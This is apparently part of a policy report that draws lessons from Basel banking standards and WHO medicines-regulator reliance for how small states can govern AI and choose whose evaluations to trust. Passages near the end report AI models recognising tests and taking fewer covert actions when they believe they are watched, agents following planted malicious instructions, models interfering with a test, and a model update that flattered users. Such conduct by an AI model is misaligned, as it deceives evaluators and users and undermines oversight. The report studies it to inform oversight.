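Regulators often said openly that Basel II and III did not suit their banks, but adopted parts of them anyway. *Basel Standards and Developing Countries* (Beck, Dafe and colleagues, 2018) traces this to several groups. Politicians in Ghana, Rwanda and Kenya wanted to attract foreign investors and build financial centres. Large Nigerian banks wanted to expand abroad and needed to reassure foreign regulators, while their own regulators worried that adopting the standards quickly would endanger weaker local banks. Officials in Vietnam wanted a common language with the home supervisors of incoming foreign banks. In the West African monetary union, the regional banking commission pressed ahead, encouraged by its peers and the International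 Monetary Fund, though most local banks did little business abroad and were unenthusiastic about the standards.

International advice was inconsistent. The IMF pushed Basel II in francophone West Africa, but Belize said in the survey that it was avoiding Basel II on the IMF's direct advice.

Stories like these are easy to collect, so Jones and Zeitz (2019), in *Financial convergence in the financial periphery*, tested four of the motives statistically on more than ninety jurisdictions. They asked whether a country's adoption followed that of the particular countries it had ties with. They looked at the home countries of foreign banks inside its borders, the countries where its own banks operated, fellow members of twelve networks of bank supervisors, and countries with the same sovereign credit rating, which compete for the same investors. For each kind of tie they calculated a *spatial lag*:

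L_i = Σ_j w_ij · y_j

Here y_j is the number of Basel II components that country j had adopted, and w_ij is the weight of its tie to country i. The weights for each country add up to one, so the lag is an average. A country tied to five others that had adopted two components each scores 2, and a country whose only tie is to a full adopter scores 10. The study then tested whether the previous year's lag predicted the country's own count, controlling for its region, the depth of its financial sector, corruption, IMF programmes and other things. It included a fifth lag for trading partners as a placebo, to test whether any close economic tie would have produced the same result.

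In 2008, a country had adopted about 0.57 more components of the Basel standards for each additional component adopted, on average, in the places where its banks operated. The figure for supervisors' networks was 1.09. Trade ties did not predict adoption. By 2013, the Basel Committee had taken in the larger emerging economies, and 65 mostly smaller countries remained in the sample. Among these, only competition for capital predicted adoption. A country whose rivals had adopted three more components had itself adopted 0.83 more.

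The network effect also appeared in a second type of model, but the effect of banks abroad did not. The influence of incoming foreign banks faded once the analysis included the other ties, although the paper opens with a comparison that suggests their origin matters. Colombia and Madagascar each had six foreign-owned banks in 2008. Colombia's came from Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States, and it had adopted six components. Madagascar's came from France, Mauritius and Mali, and it had adopted one. The study also cannot rule out that members of a network resemble each other in some unmeasured way. Even so, these results make it hard to believe that regulators chose components mainly based on what their own banks needed.

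AI rules could spread in the same way, through regulators' networks and summit declarations. Some of the commercial pressure already exists. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a study of organisations in four African countries, lists the ways the Act can reach a company there. The law may apply directly, a European customer may write the requirements into a contract, evidence of good AI governance may become a practical condition of getting business, or a supervisor may start asking questions. An African company that sells credit scores to a European lender faces this pressure, but an African bank that uses a fraud detector internally may not. The exporter has to satisfy its European customer whatever the law at home requires, so a government does not need to impose the whole Act on every clinic and start-up for the sake of a few exporters. It could usefully help those exporters with the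 paperwork.

### The costs of copying

Complex rules are a greater burden on regulators than strict ones. More than a third of African regulators already demanded more capital than Basel II or III required, according to Jones and Zeitz, but they lacked people who could run the new rules. Even the simple method for default risk also requires supervisors to vet rating agencies and check how banks use the ratings. This takes specialists away from other work, and Jones and colleagues warn that Basel II and III can crowd out more basic tasks, such as making the regulator independent and giving it power to act early against a failing bank.

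Some rules also depend on institutions that some countries lack. The Basel II method for default risk relies on credit ratings, but many countries have no rating agency of their own, and the global agencies rate only the largest companies. Without ratings, the risk weights are much the same as under Basel I, and the regulator has a longer rulebook to apply for almost no gain. Pillar 3 also relies on investors to read what banks publish and sell the shares of reckless ones, which cannot happen where few banks have traded shares.

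Jones and colleagues argue that Basel III could also hurt borrowers by making banks less willing to lend to small firms, finance trade or fund infrastructure. They base this prediction on banks' incentives, and the brief doesn't measure lost lending. Finally, a rule can address the wrong danger. Basel III's safeguards against complex derivatives matter little in a country whose banks are more likely to fail when the price of copper or cocoa collapses.

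### Pakistan, Ethiopia and the choices in between

When the Oxford group began its study of eleven poorer countries and regions in 2015, only Pakistan, Kenya and Nigeria had put any part of Basel II or III into effect. In Pakistan, bankers who had moved from foreign to local banks made adoption easier because they already knew the rules. By January 2019, all but Ethiopia had adopted some part of the standards.

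Ethiopia's regulators concentrated on Basel I rather than the newer standards because the country had a simple banking sector, no multinational banks and little money for supervision. The government also wanted to steer credit to favoured industries, as the East Asian "tigers" had done, and the Basel approach discourages that. No powerful group in Ethiopia stood to gain from the newer standards. The comparison with Pakistan explains why the two governments chose differently, but it does not show whose banks became safer. Even for the Basel Committee's simplest text, the Core Principles for supervision, the Global Economic Governance Programme found surprisingly little evidence that compliance makes banks more stable.

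Kenya's selective adoption of the Basel banking standards is a more useful model than Bolivia's approach. Its central bank took the simple methods of Basel II and rejected the model-based ones. From Basel III it took the new definition of capital and the permanent buffer, but it kept its own simpler liquidity rule, which arguably fits Kenyan banks better. Bolivia reported having rules for all ten components of Basel II in 2015, including the advanced ones, while its finance ministry added interest rate caps and lending targets that work against those rules. A full set of rules on paper may be a poor guide to what banks actually do.

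Regulators can also narrow whom a rule covers or rewrite the rule itself. The United States applied its most advanced Basel III requirements to only 15 banks. Indonesia, a committee member that does face peer review, wrote a much simpler rule for securitisation (the bundling of loans for resale) because its banks hardly did any. The reviewers still judged the country "largely compliant" and called the simpler rule appropriate for such a small market.

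### The case for leaving developers alone

A state that follows the Kenyan method of taking the parts that fit must decide which parts of the AI rules those are. The largest disagreement is over whether a state without a frontier developer should try to regulate developers at all.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues against campaigners who want middle powers, meaning states with some economic weight but no frontier developer, to push American and Chinese companies towards caution. Leicht accepts, as defenders of EU regulation would, that companies cannot practicably build a separate product for one market, so a condition for entering a large market is in effect a rule about how they develop their models. Leicht thinks Washington will not tolerate such rules for that reason. A developer that finds an EU rule too burdensome can oppose it with its own economic weight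 and the help of the US government. Such rules lasted when mid-level officials settled them quietly, as with the EU's data protection law, but AI now gets too much political attention for that. In Leicht's view, a middle power that keeps trying also uses scarce experts and credibility on a fight it will lose. Leicht recommends that it instead prepare for AI-assisted crime and attacks, protect its workers and economy, and develop defensive technology.

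Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that such states should instead adapt frontier AI well to their own governments and economies, which is the race they can win.

Leicht doubted that the EU would ever enforce anything burdensome. The questions that Brussels has since put to developers do not settle whether that was right, because answering them takes little effort. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) offers better evidence against Leicht's prediction. Companies complained loudly about the Code of Practice, but most of them then signed it, which suggests that they would rather comply than fight over every rule. Neither view has yet been tested by a case in which the EU tries to enforce a burdensome demand.

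Leicht's premise is stronger for a low-capacity state than for the EU. If Brussels may not be able to hold a developer to its rules, a country of 30 million people where no developer has an office is even less likely to manage it alone. But Leicht's advice assumes a state with money and specialists to redirect. Oladimeji, replying on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Leicht is writing about Canada, the EU and the UK, while countries like Nigeria first need to get into the discussion before others have settled the rules. *Resilience*, the capacity to absorb harm that precautions fail to prevent, is also expensive. *Will AI resilience protect developing nations* argues that most of the developing world cannot build enough of it by 2030, so better defences in rich countries do not excuse the careless release of a powerful model.

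That last argument gives poor states a strong reason to want strict rules for developers, but they still lack the means to enforce them. They can support such rules by signing joint texts, sending people to the meetings and backing regulators who do have leverage over developers. None of this requires a clause on developers in their own statute.

Regulating use is more promising. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) points out that thousands of local organisations deploy AI models, so a small state can regulate them more easily than it can a global social media platform. It adds that such states could then cooperate to set standards that developers would find convenient to meet. The point about local organisations seems right, but cooperation on standards needs more coordination than Leicht would expect. Tech Policy Press' *Why the global AI safety agenda cannot see African harms* gives another reason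 to start with use. Many of the harms that Africans experience come from how an institution deploys a system among particular people, and examining the model alone would miss them.

### How far EU precautions travel

A state can more safely leave developers unregulated if other jurisdictions' rules protect its users. CSET argues that developers will not train a separate model for each jurisdiction, which implies that those rules do protect them. This is called the *Brussels effect*, in which companies find it simpler to meet EU rules everywhere and other governments copy those rules.

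The second half of the effect looks weaker than it did for privacy law. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting frameworks similar to the AI Act and only Peru had passed such laws, which analysts in Peru doubted the state could oversee. That count is too low, since Stuff's *AI regulation in Africa* (2026) reports that Ethiopia's AI bill, like Kenya's, adopts the EU's risk tiers, although Ethiopia resisted Basel II for years. Stuff criticises African states for copying privacy and cybercrime laws in the same way, without much thought for local conditions, and suggests that this may be why they enforce data protection poorly. Okolo and Raji cite critics who have said much the same about other developing countries.

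Whether companies apply EU precautions abroad is a separate question, and it matters more to users. Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act* contrasts LinkedIn with tools that rank job applicants. LinkedIn runs one connected network and would find it hard to follow different rules in different places. A ranking tool uses local data and deals with people one at a time, so its maker can follow the Act in Europe and choose which parts to follow elsewhere. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* notes that some American companies responded to the EU's online content rules by creating special European versions of their services, but it also cites new data on corporate AI use that suggest the Brussels Effect may persist.

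Brookings had finished products in mind. Safety rules for frontier models work differently because some of the precautions are built into the model. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists the EU Code's examples of acceptable safety measures. Some of them change the model itself, such as removing dangerous material from the training data or training the model to refuse certain requests, and anyone who uses that model gets them. Developers can also filter inputs and outputs, limit access to vetted users, or open access in stages, and they can set these measures differently for each country.

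Even the measures in the first group can vary by country. Data cleaning is the most likely to carry over, since a developer would have to repeat an enormously expensive training run to undo it. Refusals are trained in later at much lower cost, so a company could sell a more permissive version elsewhere if it saw a reason to. Protection can also depend on launch dates. CSET notes that a developer must carry out the Code's full risk process before releasing a new model in the EU or significantly updating one there. If a company launched a model in Kenya six months before launching it in the EU, Kenyans could be using it before it had been through that process.

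So EU rules probably protect users in Freetown from some of the worst uses of a model, but less from anything that depends on filters, access or release dates. A state could check part of this cheaply. Its emergency response team and a partner in Europe could put the same prohibited requests to the same product and compare the answers. Different answers would show that the European safeguards don't extend to the state's own users. Identical answers would be weaker evidence that they do, because a short list of requests may miss a difference.

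This dispute matters little for the state's statute. A domestic duty on developers adds nothing if the EU's precautions reach the state anyway. If they don't, the state still can't enforce the duty because the developers are beyond its reach, so it must instead check the products that its banks, hospitals and ministries use.

### The choices for the example state

Time is the tightest limit, since the state's existing officials can spare about 420 working days a year for AI. If the state copied the EU's requirement that developers submit a report on each model, and ten developers each sent three a year, officials would need 300 days to read them properly, at ten days each. Checking the AI evidence of 50 ministries, banks and large hospitals, at two days each, would take another 100. Reading the ten developers' public safety frameworks, also at two days each, would take the remaining 20, leaving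 no time for incident reports.

The 300 days are the obvious thing to cut, because officials would gain a good knowledge of models they have no power to change. The 100 days go to organisations that already answer to the state, and officials can refuse a contract or question a licence if the evidence is poor.

Requiring audits would repeat the mistake of requiring credit ratings, which created demand for ratings whether or not they were accurate. The state has no auditors who can test a frontier model, so if the law required an auditor's signature, developers would buy one from auditors who couldn't do the testing.

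Checks on deployers need to cover some local conditions. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests designed in Western settings can miss ways in which a frontier system causes severe harm where resources are short. A hospital with one doctor on a night shift may act on a wrong answer that a better-staffed hospital would catch. Even without its own test laboratory, the state can ask the hospital who checks the answers, what language patients ask their questions in, and what happens when the connection fails.

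Incident thresholds also need adapting. The American laws cover only catastrophes, and almost nothing in a country of this size and income would qualify.

| Duty | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer checks | Adopt, for ministries first, then banks and large hospitals | Existing bodies already have power over these organisations. Small firms can wait, as small banks do under Basel III in the United States. |
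| Incident reports | Adapt | The state can require reports from local organisations but not from foreign developers, and it needs a much lower threshold than the American laws set. |
| Published safety frameworks | Adapt | Developers already publish these for California. The finance ministry can make suppliers hand over the framework and say whether it covers the product as sold. |
| Developer testing | Defer | No developer is within reach, and reading the reports would take 300 of the 420 days. The state should reconsider if a developer opens an office or neighbouring states agree to act together. |
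| Independent audit | Defer | The country has no qualified auditors, just as many Basel II adopters had no rating agencies. |

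## Choosing whose evaluations to rely on

The example state will learn about the dangers of AI models only from tests that others run. Medicines regulators in small countries have similarly long had to decide which foreign regulators to trust. The World Health Organization (WHO) now helps them by grading regulators and publishing the results. Nobody grades the bodies that evaluate AI models, so a state has to judge them itself.

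### How WHO grades medicines regulators

WHO introduced its Global Benchmarking Tool in 2016. Assessors use it to examine a country's legal framework for medicines and eight regulatory functions, including approving products, inspecting factories, testing samples and monitoring the safety of medicines in use. The regulator first scores itself. WHO and outside experts then check the scores, and the regulator gets a plan for closing the gaps. The assessment places the regulator at one of four maturity levels, which WHO (2021) defines in its policy on trusted regulators.

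| Level | Meaning | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some elements of a regulatory system exist | Levels 1 and 2 together: about 70 percent |
| 2 | An evolving system performs essential functions in part | See level 1 |
| 3 | The system is stable, well-functioning and integrated | Levels 3 and 4 together: about 30 percent |
| 4 | The system is advanced and keeps improving | Four formally graded: Singapore, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Zimbabwe |

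The 70 percent figure comes from WHO's *Prequalification of health products* (2026), which describes these countries' systems as inadequate or weak. The four names come from *Regulatory Spotlight*, by the consultancy Sathguru. The American and European agencies are not among the four because they entered WHO's scheme by a shorter route, so their absence is not evidence about their quality.

African medicines regulators have improved quickly. By 2025, 45 regulators in WHO's African region had scored themselves, but only 15 had gone through the formal assessment, according to a WHO progress report (2025). Seven of them had reached level 3, up from two in 2018. In August 2026, WHO announced that Mozambique had become the tenth country on the whole continent to reach that level (*Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*).

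Zimbabwe had already reached level 4 in July, the first African country to do so. Manyasi (2026), in *What China's biotechnology rise means for Zimbabwe*, describes this achievement alongside a strained health system, where the authorities have approved 14,069 extra posts to fill staffing gaps. A state can evidently build one very good regulator while many of the institutions around it lack staff and money.

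### From "stringent" regulators to listed ones

Buyers of medicines used to apply a much cruder test. In 2008 the Global Fund, which pays for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria treatment in poorer countries, defined a "stringent regulatory authority" by its membership of the International Conference on Harmonisation, a forum where regulators and drug companies agree on technical requirements. In 2017 a WHO committee excluded regulators that had joined after 23 October 2015 from the definition.

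Membership was a convenient proxy for competence, since the early members were mostly large, well-funded agencies. But the forum had no mandate to assess regulators' competence, as *WHO-listed authorities (WLA) framework* (2024) points out. The label also covered everything a regulator did, so an agency that was excellent on vaccines but mediocre on inspections counted as stringent in both. The label favoured the industrialised north, and a regulator outside the group could not earn a place however good it became.

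Since 2022, WHO has been replacing the label with *WHO-listed authority*. A government requests the assessment of its regulator, which must have reached level 3 overall and must meet the level 4 indicators for each function and product type it wants listed. WHO then assesses how consistently the regulator performs over time, and an advisory committee recommends for or against listing. WHO publishes the scope of the listing and the evidence it reviewed.

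A first listing lasts five years. After renewal, WHO monitors the regulator continuously, and a worrying event can trigger a new evaluation. If WHO removes a regulator from the list, it publishes the reasons. Whoever uses the list remains responsible for that choice, so the scheme is a form of reliance rather than recognition.

With the addition of Australia and Indonesia in December 2025, the list grew to 41 authorities from 39 countries, according to WHO (2025).

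Most of the complaints about the new scheme come from interviews that WHO's own regulation department held with 27 people, some of them in small groups. The interviewees worked for WHO, regulators, donors, buyers and manufacturers. WHO or their employers chose them for their involvement, so their complaints are stronger evidence than their praise, which counts for little. Regulators found the process burdensome and its indicators hard to interpret. Even a WHO regional official was unsure how a listing differed from a maturity level in practice. Others described political pressure from ministers, who want a listing because it helps their country's drug makers sell abroad.

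In 2026, WHO again relied partly on membership of a regulators' forum when it drew up an interim list of medical device regulators. The list has 12 regulators on it (Eglovitch, 2026, *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators*). They still have to pass an evaluation to become full listed authorities, and their interim status expires.

### Who evaluates AI models

Several governments' AI testing bodies belong to an international network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. A state that used membership as a proxy for reliability would be trusting bodies that joined because their governments wanted them to, without anyone first checking their work. The stringent list began with the same kind of unchecked membership.

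The better questions are the ones WHO learned to ask about scope, evidence and expiry, along with whether the evaluator depends on the developer for access to the model, as most AI evaluators do. Medicines regulators rarely need to ask about access, because a drug company that wants approval must hand over its data.

| Evaluator | Can it compel access? | Time with the model | What it publishes | Who pays | Exposure to a change of government |
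|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes, since August 2026 | As long as an inquiry takes, usually after release | Little; model reports are confidential | EU budget | Low for its legal powers, higher for its appetite to use them |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Typically weeks, before release | Selected results, research, free testing software | UK government | Moderate |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No; agreements with five developers | Set by agreement | Selected reports | US government | High |
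| Japan's AI Safety Institute | No | No usual period | Mainly guides to testing | Japanese government | Moderate |
| Korea's AI Safety Institute | No; the ministry can demand documents | No usual period | Research and test methods | Korean government | Moderate; the framework act gives it a legal basis |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | No | No usual period | Methods and joint test results | Singapore government | Low; one party has governed since 1959 |
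| METR | No | Three to four weeks in two 2025 cases | Reports on named models | Donors | Indirect |
| Apollo Research | No | Sometimes only days | Papers, and findings inside developers' own reports | Donors and developers | Indirect |

METR, a non-profit in California, measures how long and complicated a task AI models can finish on their own. Apollo Research, in London, specialises in whether models deceive their users or developers. Both publish more about individual models than most government institutes do, which makes them valuable to a distant state, but neither is fully independent of developers. METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepts free use of their models. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 before METR could publish it. Apollo does paid work for developers whose models it examines.

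Developers paying their evaluators is less of a concern than it sounds, because drug companies also pay fees to the agencies that assess their products. But those agencies can legally refuse approval, whereas a private evaluator that annoys a developer may not get access to its next model.

Lack of time is a more serious weakness. The European Medicines Agency allows up to 210 days of active assessment for a new medicine. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 and four with GPT-5. An evaluator with so little time tests only what it can before the release date, so readers of its report need to know what it did not test.

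An election can change what an institute evaluates, as it did in Britain and the United States. The British government elected in July 2024 kept the AI Safety Institute, but in February 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit towards crime and national security, dropping bias and freedom of speech. The institute kept testing for dangerous capabilities, so other states could still rely on it for weapons risks but had to look elsewhere for evaluations of discrimination.

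The American body changed more. Under President Biden, it published long reports with its British counterpart on one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, and its best-known report since then was about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In its tests, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times more likely than agents running on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. The commerce secretary promoted the report as a warning against relying on foreign AI. The measurements may well be right, and a ministry considering DeepSeek should read them. But the American government has an interest in which countries' models get bad public reports, so the lack of a bad report on an American model is weak evidence that the model is safe.

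Singapore's institute tests AI models in languages other than English, something the larger institutes mostly neglect. In 2025 it led an exercise in which members of the international network tested two openly downloadable models in ten languages, including Kiswahili. The exercise was small, but a state whose people use AI in a language few testers speak may learn more from it than from a thorough evaluation in English.

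### What a good evaluator can miss

Even a careful evaluation soon goes out of date. It can also miss dangers that depend on local conditions; an evaluator in London, for example, has no reason to simulate a night shift with only one doctor.

A newer problem is that models can often recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The best model scored 0.83 and the human comparison group 0.92.

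A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apollo and OpenAI, found that it does. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to stop taking covert actions, such as hiding what it had done from its user, and the rate of these actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it was probably being tested. When the researchers manipulated this awareness, covert actions became rarer as it rose and more common as it fell. Some of the improvement therefore came from the model behaving better when it thought it was being tested.

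By early 2026, Apollo had declined to give a formal assessment of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the model remarked so often that it was being tested, according to Anthropic's documentation for the model. Apollo had seen no flagrant misbehaviour. A relying state should count Apollo's decision in its favour, because an evaluator that never reports an inconclusive result is either very lucky or not checking for problems with its tests.

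Models can also interfere with a test outright, as the two OpenAI models did when they hacked into Hugging Face.

A report that a model can do something dangerous deserves more trust than a report that it cannot. Once testers have watched a model carry out a cyberattack, they know it has that ability, whatever else they missed. When testers see nothing, the model may lack the ability, but they may also have had too little time, or the model may have noticed it was being tested and held back.

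### Depending on one power

Most of the strongest models are American, and so is the body with the most formal agreements to test them. A state that relies on both depends heavily on the United States. The export directive of June 2026 showed that the US government can cut off foreigners' access to a model by decree, so it can presumably also stop its testers from sharing results.

On 13 September 2026, at the New Delhi summit of the BRICS group of large emerging economies, South African President Cyril Ramaphosa proposed an alternative, an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI. SAnews' *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the plan also includes principles of human control, compulsory reporting of serious incidents, safeguards that tighten as models grow more capable, and investment in developing countries' own AI capacity.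 Ramaphosa compared this with existing outside oversight of pharmaceuticals, aviation and banks, and cited the head of Anthropic as agreeing that AI companies need external checks.

SAnews mentions no host, budget or timetable. A larger difficulty is access to American models, because BRICS has no legal authority over their developers, who seem unlikely to volunteer unreleased models to a body that includes Russia and China. Chinese models are easier to test because developers such as DeepSeek publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and anyone with enough computing power can test them without permission. African governments and companies are likely to use such models because they are cheap, so testing them would be useful.

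The American problem would also arise here, because China would be helping to judge its own companies' products. *Ramaphosa Backs China's Brics AI plan, warns against risks* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ramaphosa also backed China's BRICS plan for AI. His support will make some governments doubt that the mechanism would be independent. If BRICS published its test methods and raw results, outsiders could check them, and a small state could use the findings without first deciding whether the mechanism is independent.

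Others look to *mutual recognition*, under which one country's test counts in another. The preamble to the EU AI Act calls for the Commission to pursue such agreements with countries outside the EU, but these would cover checks on high-risk systems, not evaluations of frontier models. Developers would benefit from testing once instead of many times. The example state runs no tests, so it would have nothing to offer in return, and it would give up the right to disagree with other countries' results. The common evaluation framework and standard report format promised in the Paris Call would suit it better, since anyone can read a standard report without joining a treaty.

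### When the reference body weakens

The recent case from medicines is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which joined WHO's list in May 2024, when the list included 36 agencies (WHO, *Largest number of regulatory agencies for medical products approved*, 2024). In spring 2025 the US government announced that it would cut about 3,500 of the FDA's jobs. The head of the agency's vaccines centre resigned under pressure and accused the health secretary of wanting confirmation of misinformation.

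WHO did not remove the FDA from its list. The list had 36 authorities before five more joined in 2025, and it had 41 that December, so none had left. States that relied on the FDA had no need to publicly stop doing so, because it was rarely their only choice. Since January 2024, for example, Britain has accepted assessments from seven reference regulators, including those of the EU, Japan, Switzerland, Singapore and the United States.

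The approval of lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV, shows how this works in poorer countries. Zambia approved it in 12 working days in November 2025, and Zimbabwe followed soon afterwards in 18. Both used a WHO procedure that lets regulators work from trusted agencies' assessments (WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026)). By then, both the FDA and the European regulator had assessed the drug. An African agency with doubts about Washington could rely on the European assessment instead, and there would be little public record of the switch.

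That year, after cuts in foreign aid, the WHO department that runs the listing scheme lost 35 experienced staff. WHO has since added an independent expert group to check its recommendations. The group's early cases included South Africa, whose maturity level 3 for vaccine regulation WHO reassessed and confirmed in August 2026 (SAHPRA's *South Africa Maintains WHO Maturity Level 3 (ML3) for Vaccine Regulation* (2026)).

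States that rely on an outside AI evaluator would have much less time to adjust to its decline than states that rely on an outside medicines regulator. A sound approval of a medicine from 2022 remains useful if the agency that issued it declines in 2025, but a state that depends on one AI institute would have no current evaluations within months.

### A rule for the example state

The state should publish a short list of reference evaluators and, as WHO does, specify which risks each one covers. It needs at least two for every risk in case one closes.

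| Risk | Evaluators to name | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons, and cyberattacks | UK AI Security Institute; US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Both can draw on their governments' security specialists |
| Deception and loss of control | Apollo Research; METR | Both specialise in it and publish on named models |
| Chinese models with downloadable weights | US center; UK institute; later a BRICS body, if it publishes its methods | No single government's view of a rival's or its own industry is enough |
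| Failures in local languages | Singapore's institute, for methods; a local university, for the tests | No foreign evaluator covers the country's languages |
| Any of these | EU AI Office, when it takes formal action | It can see confidential reports that nobody else on the list can |

The AI Office publishes too little for a ministry to rely on routinely, but an order from it to restrict a model, or a fine for weak safeguards, would be a reason to review every public contract that uses the model.

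Listings should lapse after 12 months unless officials renew them. WHO's five years would be far too long for a field in which a new government or a lost contract can change an evaluator in a season. Officials should also suspend an evaluator at once in any of these cases:

- It loses access to the main developers' current models, or publishes nothing on them for six months.
- A government or developer blocks or rewrites its findings, or it stops disclosing who pays it.
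- Another evaluator finds a grave danger in a model it had passed, and it gives no explanation within two months.
- Most of its technical staff leave, or a new government removes the risk from its remit.

If the cause remains at the next yearly review, the state drops the evaluator and publishes the reason. That evaluator's earlier evaluations can still count for the exact versions they covered. The remaining evaluator handles the risk in question alone until officials find another.

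The list has six outside bodies, and a yearly review of each might take two days. The six reviews would then use 12 of the 300 working days that the state saved by not asking developers for reports on every model.

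## Turning a foreign evaluation into a national decision

Once officials have a list of evaluators they trust, they need a routine for using those evaluators' reports. Each report covers one version of a product, in certain languages and for certain uses, and a ministry has to work out how much of it applies in its own country. Medicines regulators in poor countries have had such a routine for more than a decade.

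### How one medicines regulator relies on another

WHO (2021) describes four levels of effort in its *Good Reliance Practices*. A regulator can verify that a medicine is the same as the one the reference authority assessed, check that the foreign conclusions hold for its own patients, re-examine part of the data with the foreign report as a guide (an abridged review), or assess the medicine jointly with other regulators. WHO expects regulators to verify sameness at every level.

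WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines* puts these ideas into practice. *Prequalified* means that WHO has itself assessed the product, mainly so that aid agencies and poorer states can buy it with confidence. A parallel version of the procedure uses the reports of trusted national regulators. A reliance decision has five steps:

1. *Confirm that the product is the same.* The company submits the file that WHO approved, brought up to date, and declares any differences.
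2. *Obtain the full assessment.* The company authorises WHO to share its assessment, inspection and test results. WHO puts them on a secure website, which only named officials who have signed a confidentiality undertaking can use.
3. *Review what differs locally.* Tablets may spoil faster in a hot, humid climate, and patients may have other diseases or take other medicines than the people in the trials.
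4. *Decide.* The regulator has 90 days from the time it receives the reports, and another 30 to tell WHO and the company.
5. *Monitor.* The regulator watches for side effects and reviews later changes to the product, again with the reference authority's help.

### What reliance saves

Separate national reviews are slow. *Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* followed 205 products that WHO prequalified between 2009 and 2012. Typically, four to seven years passed between a company's first application anywhere and registration in the last of 20 sub-Saharan countries.

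The collaborative procedure has grown steadily. According to WHO, nine more countries joined in 2025, and countries completed 198 registrations through it that year and 1,712 since it began. The version based on other regulators' reports covered 47 countries by December 2022, according to *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry*. Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO Prequalification* gives a median time to registration of 90 days, compared with about two years by the ordinary route.

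Regulators that run several kinds of review at the same time provide better evidence. *Evaluation of the impact of reliance on the regulatory performance* covers South Africa, and *Evaluation of the Regulatory Review Process in Zimbabwe* covers applications from 2017 to 2019.

| Regulator and products | Full review | Abridged review | Verification only |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, new medicines, whole process | 619 days | 446 days | No figure |
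| South Africa, generics (copies of existing medicines), technical review | 272 days | 122 days | No figure |
| Zimbabwe, median in 2019 | 624 days (105 products) | 272 days (29 products) | 126 days (7 products) |

The table probably exaggerates the effect, because medicines were not assigned to these reviews at random. Zimbabwe gives a full review to generics that no reference authority has approved, and lighter reviews to products that one has approved. Companies with well-prepared files are therefore likely to get the faster reviews. The same seems true in South Africa, where companies took 34 days to answer the regulator's questions about the quality of a new medicine in abridged reviews and 105 days in full ones. Still, the gaps are large, and in Zimbabwe they appeared in all three years.

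Reliance has also disappointed. South Africa's regulator introduced it in 2019 and expected it to shrink a backlog of generics, but *Regulatory registration timelines of generic medicines in South Africa* found that it did not. African countries began to register a vaccine against group A meningitis in 2010, and four countries that used WHO's expedited review took 15 to 25 months, according to *Regulatory Pathways That Facilitated Timely Registration*. Rwanda's ordinary procedure took six months, though Kenya's took 34. Many regulators still don't use the lighter reviews much. *Comparison of the review models and regulatory timelines of seven countries* found in 2025 that the West African regulators it studied generally kept to their standard review.

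All these studies measure speed, but a fast decision can be wrong. In 2003 the British regulator approved Lapdap, a cheap malaria drug intended for Africa, and several African countries licensed it too. One of its ingredients, dapsone, can destroy red blood cells in people with an inherited enzyme deficiency that is rare in Britain but common where malaria is common. Later trials in Africa found dangerous anaemia in these patients, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2008. A regulator that had confirmed only that the tablets were the same as those approved in Britain would have had no reason to delay licensing them. The third step, which looks for local differences, is meant to catch such risks.

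### Sovereignty and skills

Critics object that a state that relies on foreign assessments gives up part of its sovereignty. WHO stresses that the final decision stays with the relying regulator. But in practice a regulator is independent only if it can disagree with the foreign assessment, and approval times don't show whether it can. An office that approved every application within two weeks would do very well in the studies above. Refusals, extra warnings on the local label and requests for more data would be better evidence of independence.

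The objection is weaker for frontier AI because the example state has no tests of its own to give up. Without foreign evaluations, its ministries would have to depend on what the seller tells them. The state can also keep some independence by publishing the reasons for each decision, including which parts of the foreign report it did not accept.

The other objection is that reviewers who only read other people's assessments will forget how to make their own. WHO answers that reliance needs experienced staff, since somebody must judge how foreign findings apply locally, and that regulators should keep up their skills in work they cannot delegate, such as monitoring side effects. It adds that detailed foreign reports are good teaching material. This seems right, but nobody learns to run a test just by reading about one. A state with no AI testers risks never acquiring the skill, so it should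 do the local part of the testing itself, even if the test is small.

### Whether the model is the same

Two medicines count as the same if they match in their ingredients, strength, form, intended use, manufacturing process and suppliers. Medicines can change after approval, and WHO assessed 138 changes to prequalified vaccines in 2025. But makers must report such changes and get approval before making serious ones. AI developers rarely have either duty towards a foreign ministry.

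In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI's pre-release tests had looked good. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so a ministry with a March evaluation of "GPT-4o" could not have told from the name that the evaluation no longer applied.

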